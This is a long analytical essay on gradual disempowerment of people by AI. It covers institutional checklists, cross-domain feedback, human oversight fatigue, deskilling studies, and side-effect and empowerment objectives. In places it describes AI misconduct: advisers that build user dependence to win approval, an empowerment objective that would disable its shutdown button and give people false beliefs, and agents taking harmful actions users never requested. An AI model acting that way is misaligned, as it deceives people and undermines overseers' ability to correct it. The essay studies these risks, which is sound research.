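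Hungary offers a closer parallel to the inspector who approves every delegation separately. In *The Rule of Law and the Frankenstate*, the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele (2013) described how Viktor Orbán's government combined ordinary legal rules into a system that was very hard to vote out. She compared such a state to Frankenstein's monster because its rules were unremarkable in the legal systems they came from.

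Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 per cent of the vote in 2010 and two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to replace the constitution. When European critics objected to a new law, the government could often point to a similar one in another democracy. For example, Britain elects its members of parliament in single-member districts where the candidate with the most votes wins, many countries add seats from party lists, and in many American states the ruling party draws the district boundaries. Hungary's new electoral system combined versions of all three with other changes that favoured the largest party. In 2014 Fidesz won about 45 per cent of the list vote and again took two-thirds of the seats.

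Scheppele criticized the checklists that international bodies often use to judge how well a country is governed. A checklist has separate items for whether there is a constitutional court, how its judges are chosen, and which cases they may hear. A country's rules can be acceptable on every item even if together they leave no court able to stop the government.

This is good evidence that checking items one by one can miss a loss of accountability. It is weaker evidence for gradual disempowerment, because Fidesz designed the Hungarian system deliberately and could choose the rules that would help it most in combination. A hundred ministries that each automate their own work have no such plan, and some of their choices will probably cancel out. Gradual disempowerment needs something else to push the choices in one direction, such as pressure on every ministry to cut costs. Hungary's opposition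 also knew whom to blame, and that would be harder to work out if nobody had designed the result.

### How a loss in one domain spreads

When people lose influence over the economy, culture or the state, their influence over the other two can also weaken. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes several of the connections. Companies with economic power pay for political campaigns and control the media. Governments decide which industries are profitable. Stories and opinions affect what people buy and which policies they will accept.

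A simple calculation shows why the strength of these connections matters. Suppose AI directly costs people *d* points of influence in each of the three domains, on a scale of 100, and each point lost in one domain costs another *s* points in each of the other two. The total loss *x* in each domain is then

*x* = *d* + 2*sx*, or *x* = *d*/(1 − 2*s*).

If *d* is 10 and the domains are not connected, people lose 10 points in each domain. They lose 12.5 points if *s* is 0.1 and 50 points if *s* is 0.4. If *s* reaches 0.5, each loss keeps causing others until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured *s*, and it surely differs from one pair of domains to another. A small error in estimating it could determine whether the predicted loss is tolerable or complete.

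Sahoo simulated a more elaborate version, set in a future where AI matches people at everything. In the simulation, institutions keep responding to the latest visible crisis, so the people who could have planned ahead leave or get moved to emergency work. Without countermeasures, people's capacity to govern fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Procedures for challenging AI decisions and rules that directed attention to important problems delayed this to 25 to 35 years. These figures follow from the equations and settings Sahoo chose, so they are not evidence of how long the process would take in a real country.

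Connections between the domains also complicate the remedies. If wages collapse, the obvious response is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for nearly everything they buy, and the state would depend on the companies. Duvenaud expects this to damage tolerance too. People who create their own wealth lose little when a neighbour succeeds, but if they all live on a fixed pool of public money, each group has a reason to argue that other ways of life deserve less, and the government has to decide between them. He compares the recipients to baby birds cheeping for food. He admits that the argument weakens if people can persuade the government to enlarge the pool.

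Alaska has tried a small version of this since 1982, when it began paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Cutting the dividend is politically risky. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker reduced it by about half, to roughly $1,000. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year, ruling that residents have no right to the money until the legislature approves it. Walker was deeply unpopular by 2018 and abandoned his campaign for re-election. Alaskans kept some power over the dividend, but most of them also had jobs. The cut would have hurt a family with no other income much more while it waited for the next election.

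Other remedies have similar side effects. Breaking up a dominant AI company would reduce its political power, but in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, more competition leads firms to automate more. A law against AI systems that make public debate too uniform would give officials more say over what people read. Sahoo proposes barriers between the domains, including limits on companies' political speech and on the movement of capital, and accepts that they would be inefficient.

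Remedies can also reinforce one another. For example, if most families owned and controlled shares, a government could not stop their dividends as easily as it could stop a basic income.

### Whether people would fight back

People may be less passive than all of this implies. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh, he finds that societies slide towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He considers this implausible because people notice that a technology threatens them, organise against it and change its course.

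Jedlička points to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. The people whose jobs are now at risk are often skilled professionals, so they may organise better than the Luddites did. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party can control how quickly companies introduce AI, so he expects countries to follow many different paths rather than one global decline. Some of the resistance may come before very powerful AI arrives. He uses the term "social singularity" for a reaction to its expected arrival that is strong enough to redirect its development.

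In the simple calculation, this amounts to a missing term. If people win back *r* points for every point they are down, the total loss becomes

*x* = *d*/(1 − 2*s* + *r*).

If *d* is 10 and *s* is 0.4, an *r* of 0.3 reduces the loss from 50 points to 20. Jedlička is right that a forecast without a term like *r* will be too pessimistic.

A supporter of the argument can answer that *r* depends on the influence people are losing. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and the poll tax protest worked because the government needed the money and had too few people to collect it. If *r* falls from 0.3 to 0.1 as AI takes over the work, the loss rises from 20 points to 33. The second of the six claims by Kulveit and colleagues is about this kind of resistance, so their argument includes feedback that helps people, but they think AI will weaken it.

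Not all supporters expect a quiet decline. Duvenaud imagines that 30 or 40 per cent of people might have no job and plenty of time to protest. He thinks a state that let them disrupt as freely as people can today would collapse, so governments would restrict that freedom, and resistance would speed up the loss of political rights. This is speculative, and a government facing so many angry voters might prefer to give them what they wanted. Jedlička himself accepts that an upheaval could strengthen the existing order if a government suppressed it.

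Compliant systems also give protesters fewer obvious targets. The Luddites could break the textile machines that were lowering their wages, but it would be much harder to start a movement against an accurate tax reminder or a well-drafted regulation. Mass unemployment would still be easy to notice. Differences between countries offer more lasting protection, because a country that still relied on its people could show others that this was possible, as long as it didn't fall so far behind its rivals that its voters abandoned the approach.

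Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that people could lose control permanently even while living peacefully with AI. He does not claim that resistance will succeed. His criticism makes a smooth and universal decline seem less likely, but a country could still reach the same result after a good deal of conflict.

### Whether institutions would have time to adapt

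In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue more optimistically that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to keep up. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slow process of changing how organisations work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over a similar period. They also expect that, as AI takes over tasks, more and more human work will consist of specifying what it should do and supervising it.

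Recent evidence supports part of this, since AI systems have improved at paid work much faster than the labour market has changed. Gradual disempowerment could still happen over decades, but slow change gives people more time to see problems and correct them, as they did after the Industrial Revolution with factory laws, trade unions and a wider right to vote. However, nineteenth-century workers won many of those reforms while employers and armies needed them. The reforms are good evidence that institutions can adapt under pressure from people whose labour matters, but they tell us little about institutions that no longer face that pressure.

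Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people will still be needed to control AI. If they are right, the third claim in the argument for gradual disempowerment is wrong, or at least badly overstated, and the rest of the argument is much weaker. The two sides therefore disagree more about the future of human work than about institutions, and especially about whether the people who supervise AI will have the time and knowledge to overrule it.

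### What experts expect

Expert estimates show how seriously some informed people take this, though they can't settle it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds from September to November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. One of the 24 risks in the survey was "loss of human agency and autonomy". It covered people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control, which might make people feel disempowered or lose mental abilities.

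Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, and 127 of them claimed expertise in loss of human agency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant something like a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. Loss of human agency was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity. But on average the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions.

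That result is only loosely connected to gradual disempowerment. The category does not specify whether the AI systems are compliant, and the experts interpreted it differently. One kept a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, or 5 per cent with precautions, because of gradual disempowerment and the risk of locking in today's values. Another was thinking of people who rely on chatbots for emotional support and of the danger of suicide. Five years is also short for a process that may take decades. The experts were more worried about power becoming concentrated among AI owners, which they gave an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, or 11 per cent with precautions.

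Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do. Their scale may also suit sudden harms, such as attacks, better than gradual social change.

Duvenaud's estimate is much higher. In August 2025 he told Wiblin that he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, meaning that almost everything he values would have been destroyed, even if people were not literally dead. Wiblin had asked him to divide the figure between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but he gave only the total. He thought gradual disempowerment would most likely get some way before AI systems turned out to be misaligned or took over quickly. Much of his estimate may therefore concern AI systems that are not compliant.

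Duvenaud's estimate of the chance of doom also depends on his values. He counts it as doom if competition replaces humanity with other beings, even fairly interesting ones. He said his estimate would be only 5 to 10 per cent if he thought a future full of flourishing competitors was good. About nine-tenths of the figure therefore comes from his view of what would make the future worth having, which someone could reject while agreeing with all his predictions about AI.

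## Whether people would notice and could take control back

If the housing association's board tells its AI system to stop, the system stops. But the board gets control back only under three conditions that corrigibility does not guarantee: somebody must first see a reason to give that order, the staff must then be able to do the work or direct others to do it, and the association must be able to bear the cost.

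### Asking an honest adviser

People with honest and capable AI advisers could ask them whether they are losing control. The board could ask how hard it would be to run the association without the system, both now and in five years, and what the board should change. A compliant system would have to answer truthfully. This may be the best objection to the scenario, because gradual disempowerment seems to require that people with excellent advisers never ask them an obvious question.

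In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one critic expected people to ask AI systems what would follow from different ways of running companies and governments, and to reject any arrangement that would leave them powerless. Shareholders, board members and ministers would have reason enough to do this because they want to keep their own power. If a few organisations drifted from their purpose anyway, other people's AI advisers would point it out, and courts or voters could deal with those organisations. The critic worried that some people would use AI to seize power from others, but couldn't believe that very powerful people would lose control of their own organisations without once asking for advice.

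A comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* names Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger among those who see gradual disempowerment as a real problem but not, by itself, an existential threat. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't respond to the problems as they emerge.

One of the paper's authors responded to the critic by questioning who would do the asking. In this author's view, chief executives and prime ministers serve their institutions at least as much as they direct them, mostly without realising it, and get money, status and some of the institution's power in return. They may not want to know whether the institution still serves anybody else. The author also imagined an adviser that correctly tells a citizen that only a sweeping reform of the government would prevent disempowerment, but then explains that it isn't allowed to help with anything that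 could destabilise the government and offers her mental health advice instead.

That last reply works only where lawful reform is impossible. In a functioning democracy, a compliant system could help the citizen write to her representative, organise a campaign or stand for election.

Another participant doubted that good advice makes people wiser. Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have warned him that price controls would harm Venezuela, but he imposed them anyway. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American officials obstructed testing, although they could have recognized that this was a bad idea without an AI system's advice. But junior officials tend to ask what the standard procedure is, and senior officials tend to ask which decision is least likely to embarrass them. An honest adviser can answer both questions correctly without anyone learning that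 the policy is a mistake.

Even people who want the right answer may make poor use of an adviser. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written cases. Doctors without it scored 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. GPT-4 is an old model now, and doctors may since have learned to use such systems better, but the trial still shows that people can gain little from an adviser that outperforms them.

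The objection does make it implausible that nobody would notice until it was too late, since somebody will ask, and many people already have. It is less reassuring about a board that asks only about the next delegation. An honest adviser might reply every year that the change will make the work slightly harder to take back. The board would learn more from a ten-year forecast, but it would have to think of asking for one.

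People may also misjudge how closely they are watching. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, found that participants checked more or less carefully depending on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Much of this variation was sensible, but some participants kept prompting the AI and approving its actions without thinking about the content. Some accounts suggested that people hadn't noticed at the time that they were checking less, so they might sincerely have said they were in control if asked that day.

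### An adviser whose influence grows with use

An honest answer is also less useful if the person who hears it can no longer judge it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a system that can only give advice, which its user is always free to ignore. His example is a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't work out the route herself. Her goals haven't changed, and nobody has forced her to do anything.

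The model tracks *e*, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message, it becomes

(1 − *d*)*e* + *g*(1 − *e*),

where *g* is how much the message builds reliance and *d* is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose *g* is 0.01, reliance doesn't fade and the person starts with none. After 100 such messages, *e* is about 63 per cent, although no single message raised it by more than one percentage point. If *d* is also 0.01, reliance levels off at 50 per cent.

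Oberman measures a person's power by what she can guarantee for herself whatever the adviser says. His disempowerment index compares what she could have achieved alone at the start with what she can expect now:

loss = past steering + lost guarantee − help received.

Suppose the housing association could originally reach 100 on some scale without advice. It then followed advice to sell its workshop and can now reach only 80 alone, so past steering accounts for 20 points. It also relies on the adviser so much that bad advice could push it down to 56, so the lost guarantee is 24 points. Because the advice is good, the association can expect 90, which makes the help worth 34 points and the index 20 + 24 − 34 = 10. With slightly better advice, the index would be zero even though the association could still guarantee itself only 56. A low index can therefore mean that people have kept their power,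 or that they have lost it to an adviser that treats them well.

The main assumption, which Oberman calls "echo", is that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done anyway, including carrying on as before. More influence then never leaves the adviser with fewer options, so it can't increase what the person can guarantee. This is realistic for a system that can write almost any text. The model also assumes, more doubtfully, that people either follow the advice or act as if they hadn't heard it. A driver told to turn left might instead guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third road. Good advisers often improve people's own judgement in this way, which the model leaves out.

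Oberman then asks when an adviser that seeks approval would deliberately build reliance. In his example, a message that builds reliance lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1 points, because it is slightly less useful than the best answer. The first such message also raises *e* by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points in every later round, since people who rely on an adviser rate it more highly. Each round counts for 5 per cent less than the one before. The total gain from that first message would be 0.097 points in a 15-round session, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and 0.102 points in a 16-round session, which is more. Wiping the adviser's influence every 15 rounds would therefore remove the incentive.

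A compliant adviser wouldn't give a worse answer to make its user dependent, so this part of the model is a warning about systems trained to win approval. The calculation also assumes that the most useful answers build no reliance. But the driver in the example stopped checking the directions because they were good, which suggests that useful answers build reliance too. If they do, *e* can rise even when the adviser has no reason to raise it.

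The model also supports the earlier doubts about judging one action at a time. Oberman considers a safety check that limits how far a message can shift a user's behaviour, given how much the user already relies on the adviser. Every message passes because the limit rises with the user's reliance. A cap set from outside does better, since it limits how much of the user's guarantee can be lost. But neither a cap nor a regular reset undoes past steering or stops the user's own skills from fading. Oberman adds that the people who would have to maintain a cap for a whole society use AI advisers themselves.

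### Skills with the AI switched off

Some of the clearest measurements of how AI assistance affects a skill come from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the procedure. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of patients in whom she finds an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, the software raised this share from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

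Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors performed without AI software after they had become used to it. According to a summary by Zhou (2025), the retrospective study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4 per cent afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

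This kind of comparison can't show that AI caused the fall, because the patients or the workload may also have changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised caution for this reason. Sánchez also treats the result as a signal that still needs testing.

A Norwegian trial looked for the same effect and didn't find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

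| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. This is reassuring about skill loss but mildly disappointing about learning, because Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last. The trial can't rule out modest changes in either direction. Each doctor was supposed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase, but three of the less experienced ones performed 25 or fewer in the last.

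The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI with some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may last only until doctors practise unaided again. That would help anyone trying to take work back from an AI system, provided that the people who once did the work are still available to practise.

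There is less evidence on beginners, who matter more in the long run because they will eventually replace the experts. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained conventionally. The AI-trained doctors performed better later, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

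All these doctors still handled the instrument and examined the bowel themselves while software pointed things out, whereas the housing association's staff stopped scheduling repairs altogether. The staff's skills may well fade faster than the doctors', and a trainee who joins after the delegation will have none to regain. But the Polish figure doesn't establish a general rate at which AI erodes human ability.

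### Approving out of habit

Skilled people also need a real opportunity to intervene. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. The association's board still has the authority, but it has little independent evidence about the budget, and two questions at one meeting don't suggest that the board spends much time reviewing it.

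Passi, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh draw on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. As automation improves, its operators get less practice and lose touch with what is going on, so they are least prepared when something unusual happens. AI agents make this harder because users have to approve individual steps, follow a long plan and foresee its consequences while doing their own work. Tired users approve more quickly. If developers train the system on those approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next review even less careful.

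People might adapt to AI agents, as they learned to judge search results. Passi and his co-authors reply that a search engine gives people something to read, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, often faster than they can follow. They offer no new measurements, but some are now available from a company that sells such agents.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. In earlier Anthropic research, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more freedom.

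A 97 per cent approval rate could mean that nearly all the commands were safe. To find out, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Even so, these results suggest that human approval is a weak safeguard, especially in long sessions.

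Ordinary users of Claude Code approve nearly every request to run a command but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. People evidently can review an agent's work when they are deciding on a direction they care about, rather than judging the sixtieth command in a row. Likewise, the board might do better to examine three assumptions behind the budget than to sign every order for parts.

One person can still supervise only a limited number of systems. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, borrow the idea of a manager's "span of control" and argue that organisations need to know how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. The number will depend on the task, and more critical work justifies more expensive supervision. Adding agents without adding reviewers therefore loosens oversight, even if the rules stay the same.

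### Easy to stop, expensive to do without

Suppose the association could take back its repairs and budgeting, but having people do the work would cost £30,000 a year more than using the system. The board thinks having its own figures and judgement would be worth £60,000 a year. Over ten years, taking the work back would bring a net benefit of £300,000, before the cost of making the change.

In the first year, the change costs £20,000, mostly for temporary staff, and is clearly worthwhile. By the sixth year, the association would have to recruit and train a team, rebuild its contacts with suppliers and run both arrangements side by side for months, which would cost £400,000. The board now does better to keep the system, although it values control as much as before. The off switch would still work, but if the board simply used it one January, tenants could be without heating for weeks and the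 association might not survive.

This problem led Carey and Everitt to add caution to their conditions for human control. Common ways of grading tasks by risk can miss it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter safeguards for actions that people can't undo, such as deleting a database or sending an external email, than for reversible ones, such as drafting an email. By this standard, drafting a budget is very safe because the board can throw the draft away, but finding someone to replace the employee who used to prepare the budget by hand is much harder.

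A compliant system could make itself easier to replace by documenting its methods, coaching new staff and checking their work until they no longer needed it. A departing contractor with a grudge might not help in this way. The Norwegian trial is a reason not to rely on this too heavily, because doctors who performed better with AI didn't clearly keep the improvement. But that software only marked growths on a screen and wasn't designed to teach.

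Competition can give people a good reason not to take control back, even when they clearly see what they are losing. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said that people who don't use AI tools "will be behind, because others are using AI tools". Another felt that AI made the work faster but that generating everything with it was making their coding skills "rusty".

In the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one participant described two competing groups of people with AI systems. The first group asks its systems to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The second asks for the same thing, on condition that its people stay in charge. The participant predicted that the first group would survive, but its people would no longer be in power.

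The critic replied, as defenders of corrigibility do, that leaving people the final say would put a group at almost no disadvantage, so if the two groups started out equal, the one that did this would still win about half the time.

They may have different kinds of control in mind. An owner can probably keep the final say over profits with little effort, because it can be exercised once a year, but people who are to stay able to understand and redo the work need time, pay and practice every week. The critic's argument is therefore stronger evidence that some owners would keep control than that an ordinary organisation could take its work back.

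### A hundred patients, then five hundred

In October 2026, Utah started a pilot that reduces human review in stages. It lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then up to the 500th patient, physicians review decisions after they are made, and later they check only a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

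This seems a sensible way to extend trust. If physicians find no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true rate is probably below 3 per cent, or below 0.6 per cent after 500 clean cases. These estimates assume that the physicians would recognise a mistake. Acne treatment also suits a trial, because cases are similar, creams are fairly safe and doctors elsewhere will keep treating it.

Loosening review after good results can be right even when the stakes are higher. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the human testers blocked 13.6 per cent. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those approved manually and 2.4 per cent of those using the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the groups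 may have differed in other ways. Still, Anthropic had good grounds for making the automated check the default in August 2026, because human approval was providing little control.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. A patient who gets an effective cream through an AI this week, instead of waiting two months for an appointment, would probably agree that the AI should make this particular decision.

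It is harder to decide what should trigger a return to closer review. The stages in Utah depend on the number of patients treated, which can only rise and so can't be that trigger. A serious error or a run of complaints would be an obvious one. So would a new version of the system, since the first 500 cases show only how the old version behaved.

A weekly sample may reveal a problem slowly. Suppose the system writes 400 prescriptions a week, physicians check 20 of them, and an update makes 1 per cent of prescriptions wrong. Each week's sample has an 18 per cent chance of containing a mistake. Physicians would take five or six weeks on average to find one, by which time the system would have written about 22 wrong prescriptions. If physicians recognised only half of the mistakes they saw, they would take between ten and eleven weeks.

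Triggers based on errors aren't enough to catch gradual disempowerment, because the system may keep working well while its reviewers lose the ability to judge it. Passi and his co-authors suggest watching the reviewers too. Warning signs include reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, fewer disagreements with the system, and reviewers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. An organisation can also plant known errors and see who catches them. Passi and his co-authors acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance. Employers could misuse the results, or reviewers could learn to score well without reviewing carefully.

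Whatever triggers a closer review, people have to be available to carry it out. If the Utah system grew to 50,000 prescriptions a week and each took three minutes to approve, returning to the first stage would require more than 60 doctors working full time. The state could order that return quickly, but it would have to take those doctors away from other patients.

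## Judging accumulated effects as well as single actions

A cumulative standard is a test that counts an action together with earlier actions, or with similar actions by others. An inspector applying one could have stopped the housing association's delegations at the twenty-third if she had kept a record of the first twenty-two. Developers could train AI systems to apply a cumulative standard, or include one in the rules they publish for their systems' behaviour. Boards, regulators and legislatures could also apply one without changing the systems.

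The standard has to count different things depending on how the harm adds up. Somebody has to remember the starting level to notice a slow loss, and somebody has to look at all the associations to notice harm spread over many of them. A threshold is useful only to people who know in advance where it is.

### Penalties for side effects

Research on side effects started from a much smaller problem. A robot that has to cross a room quickly may break a vase on the way, because nobody mentioned the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward for the task, so that at each step the system receives

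*r* − *βd*.

Here *r* is the task reward, *d* measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. Their preferred *d* is the average loss in how easily the system can reach each possible state of its world, compared with the baseline. Breaking a vase puts all the states with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a hundred vases rules out many more.

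They compared three baselines in tiny simulated worlds:

| Baseline | Compares the present with | Bad behaviour it can encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the system began work | Taking a sushi dish off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the system had never acted | Rescuing a vase from a belt for the reward, then putting it back to break |
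| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the system had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these |

Stepwise inaction avoided both problems and became a popular choice. But it is the worst of the three for effects that accumulate slowly, because it treats the result of every earlier action as given, as the inspector did.

Suppose the association's first delegation cuts its chance of taking control back by 3 percentage points and brings savings worth 2 points a month. A stepwise baseline applies a 3-point penalty once, so the savings exceed the penalty within two months. A starting-state baseline applies the penalty every month for as long as the loss lasts, so the savings never exceed the penalty.

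Krakovna herself later described this weakness in a forum post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). A system that opens the front door to go to the shop has no reason to close it, because one step later the open door is part of the baseline. In the vase example, she wanted to stop the system from undoing its own work, but here it would be welcome for the system to undo its action by closing the door. The equivalent for the association would be retraining somebody to prepare the budget.

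An older baseline isn't enough by itself. If each delegation saved 4 points a month, that would outweigh even a monthly penalty of 3, and all hundred delegations would go ahead. The penalty would have to rise steeply as losses mount, or become an absolute bar, to work like a rule that the chance may never fall below half its original level.

The inaction baseline is also weak because, without this system, the association might have bought a rival product and lost the same skills. Kosoy suggested a related baseline in 2021, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes as the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to the human. That baseline also falls as the human forgets how to do the work. The starting state stays fixed as a baseline, but a system that tries to preserve it has a reason to resist changes that people make for themselves. It might obstruct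 a manager's retirement for the same reason that the simulated system took away the diner's sushi.

These penalties also measure what the system can do, rather than what people can do. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used a penalty based on how far an action changes the system's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(doing nothing)|,

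where *Q*ᵢ is the value the system could attain if it pursued goal *i* afterwards. They chose the goals at random, and in one test five were enough to prevent the side effect. They penalised increases as well as decreases, because a system that becomes more able by dodging shutdown also becomes harder to correct. This penalty would register the moment when the association let its system order parts without a signature, because the system could then do more. But it would miss an employee forgetting how to prepare a budget, since her forgetting takes nothing away from the system.

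### Training systems to preserve human power

A more direct approach is to measure people's power and train the system to protect it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power by the range of goals she could achieve, without trying to guess which goals she has. With the value they recommend for one parameter, her power in bits is

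*I* = log₂ Σ *C*²,

where *C* is her chance of achieving a particular goal, reduced for any delay, and the sum covers all the goals she might have. Someone who can choose among four certain outcomes has 2 bits of power, and someone who can choose among sixteen has 4.

They then combine the power of everyone affected:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*).

The sum now covers people, and *ξ* sets how strongly the measure protects the weakest. Suppose *ξ* is 1, and the association's director and its clerk have 2 bits each, which makes *P* equal to 1. A new system raises the director to 4 bits but lowers the clerk to 1. Their total rises from 4 bits to 5, but *P* falls to 0.83, so training a system on this measure would discourage the change. The full objective extends *P* over future years and uncertain outcomes.

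Because this objective looks ahead, it could catch losses that build up slowly, and because it covers everyone in the model, it could also count harm to the neighbouring associations. Heitzig and Potham also mention using the long-term measure as a constraint on a system with some other task. The constraint could forbid any decrease in the measure, or only a fall below its initial level. The second version would work like the inspector's limit, though they warn that such constraints may be impossible to satisfy.

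So far the results are mathematical. In one simple case, a user gives the wrong order one time in ten, and the system calculates that it should ask for confirmation once before obeying. Asking once raises her calculated chance of getting what she wants, discounted for delay, from about 0.89 to 0.96. A second confirmation would not raise it further. The system would also usually let people pause it.

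But an AI with this objective would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people who rely on it would permanently lose power. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them cooperate. The first behaviour violates corrigibility and the second violates honesty, so this objective would have to be subordinate to the four requirements rather than replace them.

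The treatment of dependence is an equally serious problem, because *C* includes everything people can achieve with the system's help. Staff who couldn't schedule a single repair themselves would still count as powerful as long as the system did it for them. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start to act at random, or even against people's power. What people could do without reliable help would then affect the result. The assumed chance would need to be large enough to matter, but a larger chance would make the system pass up more useful work.

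The measure is also hard to compute, because it requires a model of how people behave and what would follow from their choices. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), gives algorithms for approximating it, but a toy world is still much simpler than a housing association, and simpler again than a country.

A simpler method has already worked with people. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained coding assistants to write only what a programmer would predictably write next, and to stop when the programmer had a real choice to make. Their method takes code that somebody has already written and picks the longest continuation whose probability, according to a language model, stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 80 per cent and the next four pieces of code have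 probabilities of 98, 97, 95 and 60 per cent, the assistant learns to write the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78 per cent said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained one with a cap on the length of its suggestions. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from it. Both problems were programming puzzles, so the result may not carry over to ordinary work.

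This assistant leaves people more of the important decisions, but under the rule it estimates the effect of one human action at a time and does not track skills. In the housing association, it would take over predictable work such as ordering boiler valves. Losing that work is harmless if the clerk uses the time to study the budget, but less so if she learned which suppliers to distrust by placing routine orders.

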